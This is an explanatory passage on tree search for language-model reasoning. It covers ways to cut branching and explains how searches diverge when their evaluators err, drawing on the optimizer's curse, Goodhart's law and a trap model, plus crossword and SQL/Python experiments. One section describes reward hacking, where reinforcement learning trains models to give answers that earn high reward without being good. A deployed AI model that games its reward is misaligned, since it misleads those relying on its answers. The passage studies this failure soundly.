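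These were mostly short mathematics problems. Li also ran an initial test on Blocksworld, where the one-candidate version kept much of RAP's planning performance with less computation. The grouping version saved more computation but found worse solutions because it branched too little.

### Ordering by the model's own probabilities

Asking the model to score every state roughly doubles the number of calls. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) avoids these extra calls by using the probabilities the model already computed while generating the thoughts. It uses Levin tree search, which always expands the state with the lowest d/π, where d is the state's depth and π is the probability of the thoughts leading to it.

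The program has to sample each thought independently. If the model lists several proposals in one reply, the probability of the third depends on the first two, so the probabilities aren't comparable. The method also requires access to token probabilities. Long thoughts may also be a problem, because π is the product of their token probabilities. A 30-token thought whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 has a probability of only 0.21, even if every likely alternative is a rewording of the same step.

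Besides saving calls, the ordering helps with a weakness of depth-first search that Pendurkar and Sharon call the initial-commitment problem. Suppose two first steps have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Below the first, the probability keeps splitting evenly, while the second leads almost certainly to a solution. Depth-first search may explore everything below the first step before trying the second. Levin tree search expands the first state, whose value is 1/0.51 = 1.96, and then the second, whose value is 1/0.49 = 2.04. It then continues below the second, because the next state there has a value of 2/0.49 = 4.1, while the states below the first have values of 2/0.255 = 7.8.

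They gave each search the same budget of thoughts and counted a thought twice if the search also asked the model to evaluate it. That is a strict rule, because evaluation only took a yes-or-no answer, but tests with equal running time gave similar results. Each search generated up to three candidates per state and stopped at its first finished answer, right or wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B on Blocksworld, the success rates were:

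| Steps in the plan | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| 6 | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| 8 | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 12 | 6.5% | 0.0% |

Levin tree search did at least as well as depth-first search in every pairing of task and model in this comparison, including those with smaller models. Some gaps are small in absolute terms. The reported success rates for two-step plans are all multiples of 1/45, so there were probably 45 tasks, which would make the difference in the first row six tasks. The largest gain was on PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions, where the 8B model solved 70.4% with Levin tree search and 49.0% with depth-first search. However, with a budget of 15 thoughts on four-step Blocksworld tasks, a 3B model did slightly better with depth-first search, which tends to finish an answer sooner.

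Beam search kept up on two-step plans but fell behind on harder tasks, because expanding three states at every level used up the budget. Pendurkar and Sharon didn't test Monte Carlo tree search, and they left out the Game of 24, where more than 40% of the smallest model's actions were invalid.

They extended the theoretical limit on Levin tree search to trees that contain only sampled thoughts. With up to three samples per state, the search generates at most 3d/π thoughts, where d/π is the lowest value for any finished answer in the sampled tree. The limit does not guarantee that the answer is correct or that the sampling included a correct one. Like the original limit, it grows exponentially with depth unless the model is almost certain of every step. Dropping the evaluator calls reduces the computation per thought, and better ordering avoids some wasted branches, but neither removes this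 growth. In the table, each additional step multiplied the success rate of Levin tree search by about 0.85 on average.

The search can also apply a temperature to the probabilities when it ranks states. In a test on four-step plans with the 3B model, a temperature near zero made the search behave like depth-first search. It solved 4.5% of tasks within 5 seconds, the most of any temperature tested, but only about 8.5% within 20 seconds. Temperatures of 0.5 to 1.5 solved 3.5–3.8% within 5 seconds and 10.5–12% within 20. A temperature of 2 made the differences between states so small that the search explored almost evenly and solved only about 2%.

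### Merging equivalent steps

When a model samples the next step ten times, several samples usually mean the same thing. An ordinary search treats "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7" as separate states and may extend both. Wang, Song and colleagues found that the average number of samples per distinct step rose steadily as they drew more, so extra samples were increasingly likely to be duplicates. Increasing the number of candidates per state from five to ten raised the accuracy of best-first search on GSM8K by only 0.5 percentage points.

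Their system, FETCH, groups the candidates after each expansion. A small embedding model turns each candidate into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering program then repeatedly joins the closest candidates or groups until all the groups are further apart than a set threshold. The search treats each group as one state with the score of its best member. Unlike merging in graph-of-thought search, this doesn't combine the contents of different thoughts.

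The standard embedding model often failed to distinguish between different numbers, which matter greatly in mathematics. Its similarity scores for pairs of GSM8K steps had a correlation of only 0.46 with human judgments. Wang, Song and colleagues trained it further on automatically labeled pairs, counting two states as equivalent if swapping one for the other hardly changed the probability the generator assigned to the following steps. This raised the correlation to 0.88 on GSM8K, but only to 0.66 on MATH.

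Merging reduced the number of generated tokens as follows:

| Search | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH, before | MATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A*-like | 550 | 480 | 2,680 | 1,580 |
| Beam | 1,550 | 1,170 | 6,500 | 6,360 |
| Best-first | 2,470 | 880 | 6,510 | 2,890 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,700 | 3,030 | 59,000 | 20,300 |

Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Beam search saved the least because it still expands a fixed number of states. Removing duplicates makes room in the beam for other states, so the benefit is more variety rather than less computation.

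With merging, best-first search on GSM8K used about as many tokens as generating ten complete chains (880 compared with 830). It solved 83.6% of the problems, compared with 81.9% for choosing the highest-scoring of the ten chains. This difference of about 22 problems could be due to chance.

FETCH is also designed to make the scores steadier. Correct solutions to the same problem often received very different scores, which made the search jump between paths and leave many unfinished. Averaging the scores of two evaluators, and training the evaluators to be less noisy, raised accuracy by one or two points in most cases. These changes saved few tokens on GSM8K and usually increased token use on MATH.

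In a full tree, merging reduces the branching factor from the number of samples to the number of distinct steps. If ten samples form four groups at each step, a tree of depth 5 has 1,024 end states instead of 100,000. But FETCH only compares candidates from the same expansion, so it can't detect when different branches reach the same state, such as the two that both left 4 and 6 in the Game of 24. These duplicates may be the larger problem in planning, where the same actions can often be taken in many orders and lead to the same state. The tests covered only mathematics, with two to eight steps per problem on GSM8K.

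### Pruning states that are not new

A method from classical planning can detect such duplicates and also discard many states that aren't exact copies. It describes each state as a set of facts, such as "block A is on block B". A state's novelty is the size of the smallest group of facts that are all true in it but were never true together in an earlier state. With a threshold of 2, the program keeps a state only if it contains a new fact or a new pair of facts.

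If a program keeps only states that contain a new fact or a new pair of facts, the number of states it can keep is limited, however long the plan is. A problem with 50 possible facts has 1,225 pairs, so the program can keep at most 1,275 states. The threshold is the largest number of facts the program checks together, which is two in this example. It has to be high enough for a solution to survive pruning, and the lowest value that works is called the problem's width. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026) calculated the width for the Game of 24 in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*. The average width was 1.74, and no game had a width above 3. On average, a program could prune 88% of the states.

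To use this idea on ordinary text, where nobody has listed the facts, the researchers gave a language model the new state and a list of the earlier ones and asked whether the new state was novel. The program pruned any state the model judged not novel. The model, Qwen3 14B, made the right decision in all 50 ordinary test cases when it could reason first, but most of these only required spotting a duplicate. It got at most one right in 50 harder cases, where the new state was not a duplicate but the classical rule would still prune it.

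So the method mainly removes repeated states, and the limit of 1,275 no longer applies. The extra prompts also get longer as the search goes on. If each prompt lists all earlier states, a search that checks 100 states must process 4,950 descriptions of earlier states in these prompts alone.

Hamm and Ajanovic tested depth-first search with two branches per state on 50 tasks in each area. The Blocksworld plans had at most eight steps, and the mathematics search was limited to six. With reasoning turned on and one call for each step, the results were:

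| Task | Solved without pruning | Tokens | Solved with pruning | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 47 | 330,000 | 42 | 18,000 |
| Logistics | 47 | 69,000 | 48 | 9,000 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 38 | 9,000 | 42 | 10,000 |

Pruning cut token use to about an eighth on Logistics, a task about delivering packages by truck and airplane, without losing accuracy. The paper's conclusion reports a saving of up to 20 times for the same performance, but the search solved five fewer tasks in the Blocksworld result closest to that figure. Pruning saved nothing on MATH, perhaps because a mathematical argument rarely returns to an earlier state the way a robot can by picking up a block and putting it down again.

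Results also varied greatly with the setup. When the model used separate calls to choose an action and predict its result, without reasoning first, pruning raised average token use on Blocksworld from 438,000 to 1,038,000, and the search solved only five tasks. For breadth-first search, several unpruned Blocksworld figures are identical to those for MATH, which looks like a copying error, so that comparison is not usable.

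A single prompt with reasoning solved 23 of the 50 Blocksworld tasks. The paper does not compare tree search with repeated sampling, although a program can easily check a Blocksworld plan and 330,000 tokens would be enough for many attempts. There is also less need for a tree on these tasks now, because Hamm and Ajanovic found that GPT-5 solved all the ones they gave it without search.

### Writing a whole plan before checking it

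In robotics, checking whether an action is possible may require a slow physics or geometry calculation. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models*, therefore counted queries to a world model, a program that returns the exact result of an action or an error. They compared Boomerang, a method that starts from a complete plan, with tree searches that query the world model for every candidate action.

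Boomerang works in rounds. The language model writes a plan from start to goal, and the world model carries it out until an action fails. The language model then sees how far the plan got and what the error was, and writes a new plan from the beginning. The program reuses the results of actions it has already checked. On 600 Blocksworld tasks, with at most 20 queries to the world model per task, the averages were:

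| Method | Tasks solved | Queries | Language-model calls | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, beam search | 29% | 18.0 | 39.6 | 32,200 |
| Tree, depth-first | 37% | 16.9 | 28.3 | 23,500 |
| One action at a time (ReAct) | 52% | 13.1 | 13.7 | 51,300 |
| Boomerang | 78% | 12.2 | 5.7 | 38,200 |
| Classical planner | 63% | 14.7 | none | none |

The ranking depends on the measure. Boomerang made a fifth as many model calls as the depth-first tree but used 63% more prompt tokens, because the prompt for each new attempt includes the history of earlier attempts. However, it used fewer prompt tokens per solved task, about 49,000 compared with about 63,000 for the tree.

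The difference was larger in three other areas with 100 tasks each. Boomerang solved 82% of tasks in Logistics, 89% in Gripper and 57% in a cooking simulator, while the depth-first tree solved 4%, 31% and 17%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute the gap to how the methods use feedback. The tree searches they tested score each state without the history of the search, so they can keep choosing among states in the same dead end, while Boomerang can change the whole plan after a failure.

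The limit of 20 queries also disadvantaged tree search. A beam search that keeps two states and tries three actions from each needs 3 queries at the first level and 6 at every later one, so it would run out of queries during the fourth level. The same limit is enough to check one complete plan of up to 20 actions. The results therefore favor whole plans when checking takes a lot of time or compute, and are weaker evidence about cases where it takes almost none.

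The number of rounds Boomerang needs at a given depth depends on how well the model learns from its mistakes. If every round fixes one error and introduces no new ones, a plan with ten errors needs eleven rounds. If each new plan is no better than the last, the method amounts to repeated sampling, and the expected number of rounds grows exponentially with plan length. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues saw signs of this on longer tasks, where the model often proposed plans that had already failed, apparently because it overlooked feedback from early in its history. They describe one success on a task whose shortest plan has 12 steps, but the limit of 20 queries ruled out any solution longer than 20 steps.

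## How a search can diverge from its objective

Branching less reduces the computation a search needs, but the program still uses a score to choose which states to keep and which answer to return. If the wrong states score too high, the program can use all its allotted computation and return a worse answer than one it already discarded.

### What counts as divergence

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, write search as a maximization. From the set A of reasoning traces that the program explores with a given model and budget, it returns

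p* = the trace p in A with the highest V(p)

where V is the score. The objective doesn't appear in this formula. To compare the two, let U(p) be how well p meets the objective, for example 1 for a valid solution to a Game of 24 and 0 for anything else. Let R be the set of answers that the program could have returned with the same generator and budget if it had scored, pruned and selected differently. The search has diverged if R contains an answer with a higher U than p*, and the loss is the difference between the two.

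The value of a partial state is the value of the best answer in R that continues from it. The program therefore makes an error when it ranks a state above one that leads to a better answer in R. The error does no harm if the better state also stays in the beam.

R excludes answers that the generator would never propose, so a search that fails because the generator never proposes the right step has not diverged. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) similarly separates the generator's coverage from the evaluator's errors. A researcher can measure each by replacing the evaluator with a perfect one and counting the failures that remain. If a search solves 45% of tasks with its usual evaluator and 60% with a perfect one, divergence accounts for failures on 15% of tasks, and the generator and the budget account for failures on another 40%. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) varies the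 evaluator in this way on programming problems. Its weakest evaluator accepts every program, three artificial ones reject roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of incorrect programs, and the strongest runs all the tests.

A badly stated task is also a separate problem from divergence. If a traveler asks for the cheapest flight but forgets to mention a morning meeting, the search may return a useless ticket even though it followed the request. It would have diverged if the request had mentioned the meeting and the evaluator had scored flights only on price.

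Reinforcement learning can cause a similar failure by training a model to give answers that earn a high reward without being good. Because training changes the model's parameters, this tendency carries over to new problems. In a search, the reward guides work on one problem and leaves the parameters unchanged, as a later survey by Wei and colleagues points out. The generator produces misleading answers no more often than before, but the search program selects them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes choosing the highest-scored of several answers as using a reward model to rank rather than to train, and warns that a flawed reward model can still make "reward hacking" worse. Researchers use that term for both failures, which can combine if training on a similar score has already made misleading answers more common.

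### Forms of divergence

Suppose a search plans a technician's day. She has to repair a pump at a hospital, service a boiler at a school and return the van by 5 p.m. The pump needs a spare part from a warehouse on the far side of town, and the school admits workers only before noon. The search could diverge from this task in at least six ways:

- The evaluator accepts an illegal state. The generator proposes repairing the pump before the technician has the part, and the evaluator treats the result as normal. All later steps then depend on a repair that can't happen. Because the plan skips the drive to the warehouse, it also looks shorter than any plan that would work.
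- The program prunes the right branch. The technician can finish in time only if she drives to the warehouse first, but that takes her away from both customers. The evaluator gives this step a low score, and the program drops it.
- The evaluator scores a wrong branch above the right one. The program has two complete plans, and the one that returns the van at 5:30 scores 8 while the one that returns it at 4:45 scores 7. An exact goal test could still rescue the better plan here, but not after pruning.
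- The score leaves out a constraint. The task mentions the school's noon limit, but the evaluator's prompt asks only about driving time. Ignoring the limit often allows a shorter route, so plans that break it tend to score higher.
- The context crowds out the goal. After 30 steps, the prompt contains pages of traffic reports and part numbers, and the 5 p.m. deadline is one line near the top. The model may propose and approve steps that look sensible but ignore the deadline. A program that shortens long prompts might even delete the line.
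- The output rule returns an unfinished state. When the budget ends, the program returns the deepest state it has reached, in which the technician is still at the hospital at 4:50. It does so even if it has already found a complete plan with fewer steps. Yao and colleagues' crossword program also returned its deepest state.

### Longer plans and more candidates

Most of these problems get worse as plans get longer, while generating more candidates at each step has more varied effects:

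| Form | Effect of a longer plan | Effect of more candidates per step |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal state accepted | Worse, because each step is another chance for an error | Worse if illegal shortcuts score well |
| Right branch pruned | Worse, because the branch must survive more levels | Worse if the beam width stays the same, since more rivals compete for each place |
| Wrong branch scored higher | Worse if early scores are poor guides to distant results | Depends on which candidates get the very highest scores |
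| Constraint missing from the score | Worse for limits on totals, such as time or money | Worse, because more candidates gain by breaking the constraint |
| Goal crowded out | Worse, because the prompt gets longer | Little change, unless all the candidates go into one prompt |
| Unfinished state returned | Worse, because fewer branches reach the end | Worse, because the budget covers more branches |

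The generator may also miss the right step if it proposes too few candidates, so proposing more can help overall even where it makes divergence more likely. Whether it helps depends mainly on the kind of errors the evaluator makes, as two simple models of selection show.

### When more search still helps

In the normal-error model, each candidate's true value U follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The evaluator adds an independent error E with the same distribution, so the candidate's score is S = U + E. Because U and E vary equally, on average half of any given score is true value and half is error.

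The highest of five independent standard normal numbers averages 1.16. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the highest of five scores averages 1.41 × 1.16 = 1.64. The candidate with that score has an expected true value of half this, 0.82. Larger numbers of candidates give:

| Candidates | Score of the one chosen | Its true value | True value of the best one available |
|---|---|---|---|
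| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 500 | 4.29 | 2.15 | 3.04 |

The search diverges further from its objective as the number of candidates grows. With five candidates, the chosen one is on average 0.3 below the best available, and with 100 it is 0.7 below. The score also overestimates the chosen candidate's quality by more. The answer still improves as candidates are added, so the only reason to stop adding them is the extra computation.

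Adding candidates still raises the expected true value of the selected candidate when the evaluator is worse. This expected value is the correlation between score and true value multiplied by the average maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of candidates. The correlation is 0.71 when the error's standard deviation is 1 and falls to 0.45 when it is 2. With the worse evaluator, a search over 100 candidates reaches an expected true value of 1.12, slightly less than a perfect evaluator achieves with five.

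### The optimizer's curse

The gap between the winner's score and its true value is an example of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is likely to be an overestimate, because choosing it favors options whose errors raised their scores. If every option is truly worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner is overestimated by 0.85 on average with three options and by about 2 with 30 (Muehlhauser, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, 2011). The overestimate shrinks as the true values of the options lie further apart. Smith and Winkler corrected some figures in their original paper in 2007, but this result still held.

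Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much choosing the best-scoring candidate inflates scores in programs that improve a prompt automatically. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of the prompt. The program scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 questions, the best version's lead over the average of the four shrank to between 1% and 51% of its measured size on questions not used to choose it. By the end of the runs, the program's own scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

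A Bayesian correction for this bias pulls each score toward the average, more strongly when the score is less reliable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this kind of error is the easiest to beat because it can be corrected this way. In the normal-error model, the correction halves every score. In that model it doesn't change which candidate wins and only makes the program's estimate more realistic.

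Correcting scores for label error can change which state the program should extend when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the states' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each label has an independent error with a variance of 1. State A scores 3.0 from one label, and state B scores 2.4 as the average of ten. Shrinking each score toward the mean according to its reliability gives 1.5 for A and 2.2 for B, so the program should extend B.

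Tree search often explores some branches more than others, which can bias its choice between them. Suppose one branch has 25 end states, each with a true value of 0, and another has three, each with a true value of 0.5. If the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score averages 1.97 in the first branch and 1.35 in the second. A program that passes the highest score up the tree will tend to choose the worse branch because it has explored more of it. Averaging the scores would avoid this bias. The optimizer's curse may explain why Wei and colleagues recommend passing up the maximum when the check is a reliable pass or fail, as in programming, but an average when scores are noisy, as in mathematics.

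Even normally distributed errors can make more search harmful when a program repeatedly revises one plan and keeps any version that scores better. Suppose every revision makes the plan worse by 1, and each measured change has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. A single revision then has a 16% chance of scoring better, in which case the program keeps the worse plan. The chance that this happens at least once is 50% with four revisions and 94% with 16.

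Hu and Tang prove that in this situation performance drifts downward even though every accepted change is scored as a gain. Their experimental results were less extreme, but after the first rewrite only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. The repair step in Besta and colleagues' sorting task avoided this problem because the program counted errors exactly and could reject harmful repairs.

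### When more search makes the answer worse

In the trap model, 20% of candidates are correct and 1% are traps, meaning wrong answers that score higher than everything else. The other 79% are wrong and score below the correct ones. In the technician's task, a trap could be a plan that seems very short because it repairs the pump without the part.

The program picks a correct answer only if the candidates include at least one correct answer and no traps. The probability of this is

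0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ

where the first term is the chance of drawing no traps, and the second is the chance of drawing neither a trap nor a correct answer.

| Candidates | At least one correct | No traps | Program picks a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 95% | 64% |
| 14 | 96% | 87% | 83% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 81% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The best number of candidates is 14. Beyond that, the risk of drawing a trap grows faster than the chance of finding a first correct answer. With more than 160 candidates, the program does worse than if it had returned the first candidate unscored.

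If traps are ten times rarer, the success rate peaks at 97% with 24 candidates, but it still falls to 61% with 500 and keeps falling after that. Improving the evaluator in this way delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

The evaluator in the trap model is the more accurate of the two by an ordinary measure. Given one correct and one wrong candidate, it scores the correct one higher 99% of the time, while the evaluator in the normal-error model ranks a random pair correctly only 75% of the time. With normal errors, however, a higher-scoring candidate is better on average, no matter how high the scores go. In the trap model, scores are informative over most of the range, but every candidate at the very top is wrong.

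An ordinary test of the evaluator can miss this. If researchers check its scores on 50 random candidates, there is a 61% chance that none is a trap and the evaluator looks perfect. A search over 500 candidates is almost certain to find a trap.

A deeper search is riskier because it scores more candidates. If 1% of new candidates are traps, a beam search with k = 5 and b = 5 meets at least one 90% of the time by depth 10, after 230 candidates, and 99% of the time by depth 20, after 480. If the five thoughts that follow a trap also score higher than all other candidates because they rest on the same false claim, they fill the whole beam at the next level. Even if contradictions later become easier to spot and the scores fall, the search has already discarded the right branch.

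### Goodhart's law

Both models are examples of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, Charles Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The normal-error model is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which choosing a high score also selects for error. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. The trap model resembles extremal Goodhart, in which selection leads into a region where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds.

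The missing noon limit could also produce an extremal effect. If most ordinary plans visit the school in the morning anyway, driving time is a good measure of quality until the search selects strongly for short routes. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because typical outputs don't show the problem and the change can be sudden.

Causal Goodhart can occur when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favor length, and selection then produces longer answers that aren't better. In the fourth type, adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

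El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish harmless from harmful selection by the error's tail, the part of its distribution that contains rare, very large values. They assume that the error is independent of the true value. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between score and value among the top candidates falls toward zero, but extremely slowly. If the true value has an upper limit and the error has an exponential distribution, stronger selection eventually stops helping but does no harm, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the true value, score and value become negatively correlated among the top candidates, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

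By one estimate, when errors have a heavy tail, selecting less than about the top 14% can be counterproductive even if the overall correlation between score and value is 0.99. The same estimate puts the correlation needed to select the top 1% safely at about 0.99995. Choosing the best of 100 candidates is roughly that selective, so a high overall correlation is weak evidence that a wide search is safe.

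Independent errors do less harm than the errors in the trap model. Suppose the 1% of candidates with false top scores were correct as often as the rest. A very wide search would then return a correct answer about 20% of the time, the same as a random choice. It does worse than random in the trap model because only wrong answers get false top scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that when the size of the errors depends on true value, selection can do unlimited harm in the worst case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem more generally, without assuming independence.

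Work on choosing among complete answers reaches similar conclusions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) attributes rising and falling accuracy to competition between the tails of the score distributions. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible results of stronger selection: the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. It keeps rising when candidates with normal errors are compared, rises and then falls in the trap model, and falls from the start when a search repeatedly accepts harmful revisions. It could fall and then rise if a common kind of wrong answer outscored most correct ones, but a rare kind of correct answer scored higher still.

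The hacking threshold, a term from that paper, is the point after which more selection stops helping. In the trap model, the threshold is 14 candidates, but finding it requires knowing how often traps occur. Experiments have shown both steady gains and reversals, so neither model describes all evaluators.

### Writing without a goal test

Divergence is hardest to detect when even a finished answer can't be tested exactly, as in Yao and colleagues' creative-writing experiment. In each of 100 tasks, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of them. The tree search used GPT-4's votes to choose one of five plans, then one of five passages written from that plan. The chain of thought used one plan and one passage.

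GPT-4 also graded the passages, which averaged 7.56 for the tree and 6.93 for the chain. Yao and colleagues asked it to grade each passage five times, and the five grades typically differed by about 0.56. Over 100 tasks, this random variation is far too small to explain the gap.

Averaging GPT-4's grades doesn't remove errors it makes consistently. If it overrates smooth transitions, for example, it may vote for passages with many of them and later grade those passages highly. The grade would rise even if readers saw no improvement. Fresh questions reduce the bias in Hu and Tang's prompt experiments because they bring new errors, but a fresh grade from the same model may repeat the old errors.

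For this reason, the comparison by human readers is better evidence. Some of the paper's authors compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain's in 21, and found 38 similarly coherent. If readers had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 41 to 21 would occur less than 2% of the time. The search therefore probably improved coherence, although outside readers would have provided stronger evidence.

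It is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing a good plan. The chain involved no voting, so GPT-4 might have done as well by writing five passages and voting for the best. The result is also weak evidence about larger searches, because the program chose only twice, from five candidates each time, and both the normal-error model and the trap model predict that selecting from so few candidates helps.

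To find out whether the search diverges from its objective, researchers would have to repeat the test with perhaps 20, 100 and 500 passages and have people judge the winners each time. If GPT-4's grades kept rising while readers' preferences leveled off or reversed, the search would have diverged. GPT-4's grades alone could not show this. When Yao and colleagues had the model revise the tree's passages, the average grade rose again, from 7.56 to 7.91, but they report no human comparison of the revised passages.

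Three years later, Wei and colleagues conclude that on open-ended writing tasks where the answer can't be verified, search usually does only slightly better than good methods that don't use search.

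## Experiments on searches misled by their evaluators

Crosswords are easier to study than essays because a program can compare every board with the answer key. Yao and colleagues could therefore see which solutions their search found along the way, as well as what it returned.

### Crosswords

The test used 20 crosswords of 5 × 5 squares, each with five clues across and five down. At each state, GPT-4 suggested words for the remaining clues and rated its confidence in each. The program tried the suggestion with the highest confidence first. The search could not change letters it had already filled in, so a branch had at most ten words. GPT-4 was also the evaluator, and judged whether each remaining clue could still fit the letters on the board. If it called any clue "impossible", the program pruned the state and backtracked. After at most 100 steps, the program returned the deepest state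 it had reached.

| Method | Correct letters | Correct words | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, average of ten attempts | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Depth-first search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| The same search, best state visited | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

The search visited the correct board in seven puzzles but returned it in only four. Depth is a poor guide to which board to return because five across words fill all 25 squares, so a correct board can contain fewer thoughts than a wrong one that mixes across and down words. Picking the best visited state requires the answer key, so nobody could use that rule on a new puzzle, but a better output rule could solve up to three more of these puzzles without any more searching.

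The evaluator also rejected correct words. Small crosswords often contain rare words, such as "agend" (an obsolete form of "agendum"). GPT-4 treated it as a misspelling of "agenda". The program sometimes pruned a board that was already solved.

Turning pruning off made the results worse overall. Without pruning, the search found four solutions but returned only one. Three of the four were for puzzles that the pruned search could not solve within 100 steps. If the pruned search never visited those three solutions, it reached seven others, six of which the unpruned search missed. Pruning therefore helped under a limit of 100 steps, even though it probably cut off some solutions. Chance may explain part of the difference, since there were only 20 puzzles and the proposals vary from run to run.

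On the same reading, the output rule caused three of the pruned search's 16 failures, and pruning may have caused three more. Neither search reached a solution in the other ten, which may not be cases of divergence because GPT-4 may never have proposed the right words.

The search without backtracking could overwrite earlier words, but it had only 20 steps. This smaller budget may partly explain its poor result.

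### An evaluator of adjustable accuracy

The crossword test used only one evaluator, so it can't show how accurate an evaluator has to be. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) built an artificial evaluator whose accuracy they could set. They tested it on 500 GSM8K problems, which the model solved by writing short Python programs, and on 400 questions from Spider and 300 from Bird, which the model had to translate into SQL, a language for querying databases.

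The artificial evaluator compared a program's result with the correct one to get a score s between 0 and 1. With probability τ it returned s, and otherwise it returned 1 − s. At τ = 1 it was perfect, and at τ = 0.8 it reversed one score in five. CodeLlama-13B, an open model for programming, generated the programs for three methods:

- **Re-ranking** sampled five complete programs and returned the one with the highest score.
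- **Iterative correction** revised complete programs for up to ten rounds, keeping the highest-scored version each time.
- **Tree search** added one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It had the model finish each partial program, scored the finished versions and gave the new step the highest of those scores.

Tree search did worse than the other two methods when the evaluator's accuracy, τ, was 0.8 or lower. It improved sharply at 0.9, where it began to overtake them. Re-ranking improved steadily with accuracy. On the SQL tasks, all three methods needed about 80% accuracy to beat greedy decoding, which writes one program and uses no evaluator.

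Scoring each step by its highest-scoring completion probably makes tree search more sensitive to errors. Suppose a wrong step has five completions, all of which deserve a score of 0. At τ = 0.8, the evaluator has a 67% chance of reversing at least one of them to 1, which makes the step look perfect. The chance is 41% at τ = 0.9 and 5% at 0.99. This can happen only once in re-ranking, with five programs, but at every step in tree search.

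Chen and colleagues also measured how well real models tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Given one of each, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct program higher 76.5% of the time on Spider, 76.2% on Bird and 93.8% on GSM8K. By the standard of the simulation, it was accurate enough for tree search only on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. They considered the model too expensive for the full experiments, so they never tested tree search with it on those problems.

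They used GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, with accuracies of 67.0%, 64.3% and 72.1%. They then improved it by running each program, giving a score of zero to any that failed to run and showing the model the output of the rest. This raised its accuracy to 90.0%, 89.2% and 76.5%. The shares of tasks solved were:

| Task | Evaluator | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
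| Spider | GPT-3.5 with program runs | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Spider | Perfect | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | GPT-3.5 | 18.0% | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| Bird | GPT-3.5 with program runs | 22.3% | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Bird | Perfect | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 47.0% | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 with program runs | 47.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| GSM8K | Perfect | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% |

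Greedy decoding solved 62.3%, 16.0% and 39.4%. On Spider, every method that used plain GPT-3.5 as its evaluator did worse than greedy decoding. Tree search was so slow that it ran on only 100 of the GSM8K problems. With a real evaluator, no improvement over re-ranking was statistically significant.

On Spider, using a perfect evaluator raised the share of tasks that tree search solved from 66.0% to 76.2%, so evaluator errors explain failures on about 10% of the tasks. The search failed on another 24% even with the perfect evaluator.

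When GPT-3.5 was given the results of running the programs, its accuracy as an evaluator on Spider reached 90%, the level the simulation seemed to require, but tree search still had no advantage. The simulated evaluator made its mistakes at random, while a language model is likely to repeat the same mistake on many similar programs. Chen and colleagues also measured the 90% on a fixed set of programs, whereas a search keeps producing new ones. Reaching 90% on such a test therefore doesn't guarantee that tree search will help.

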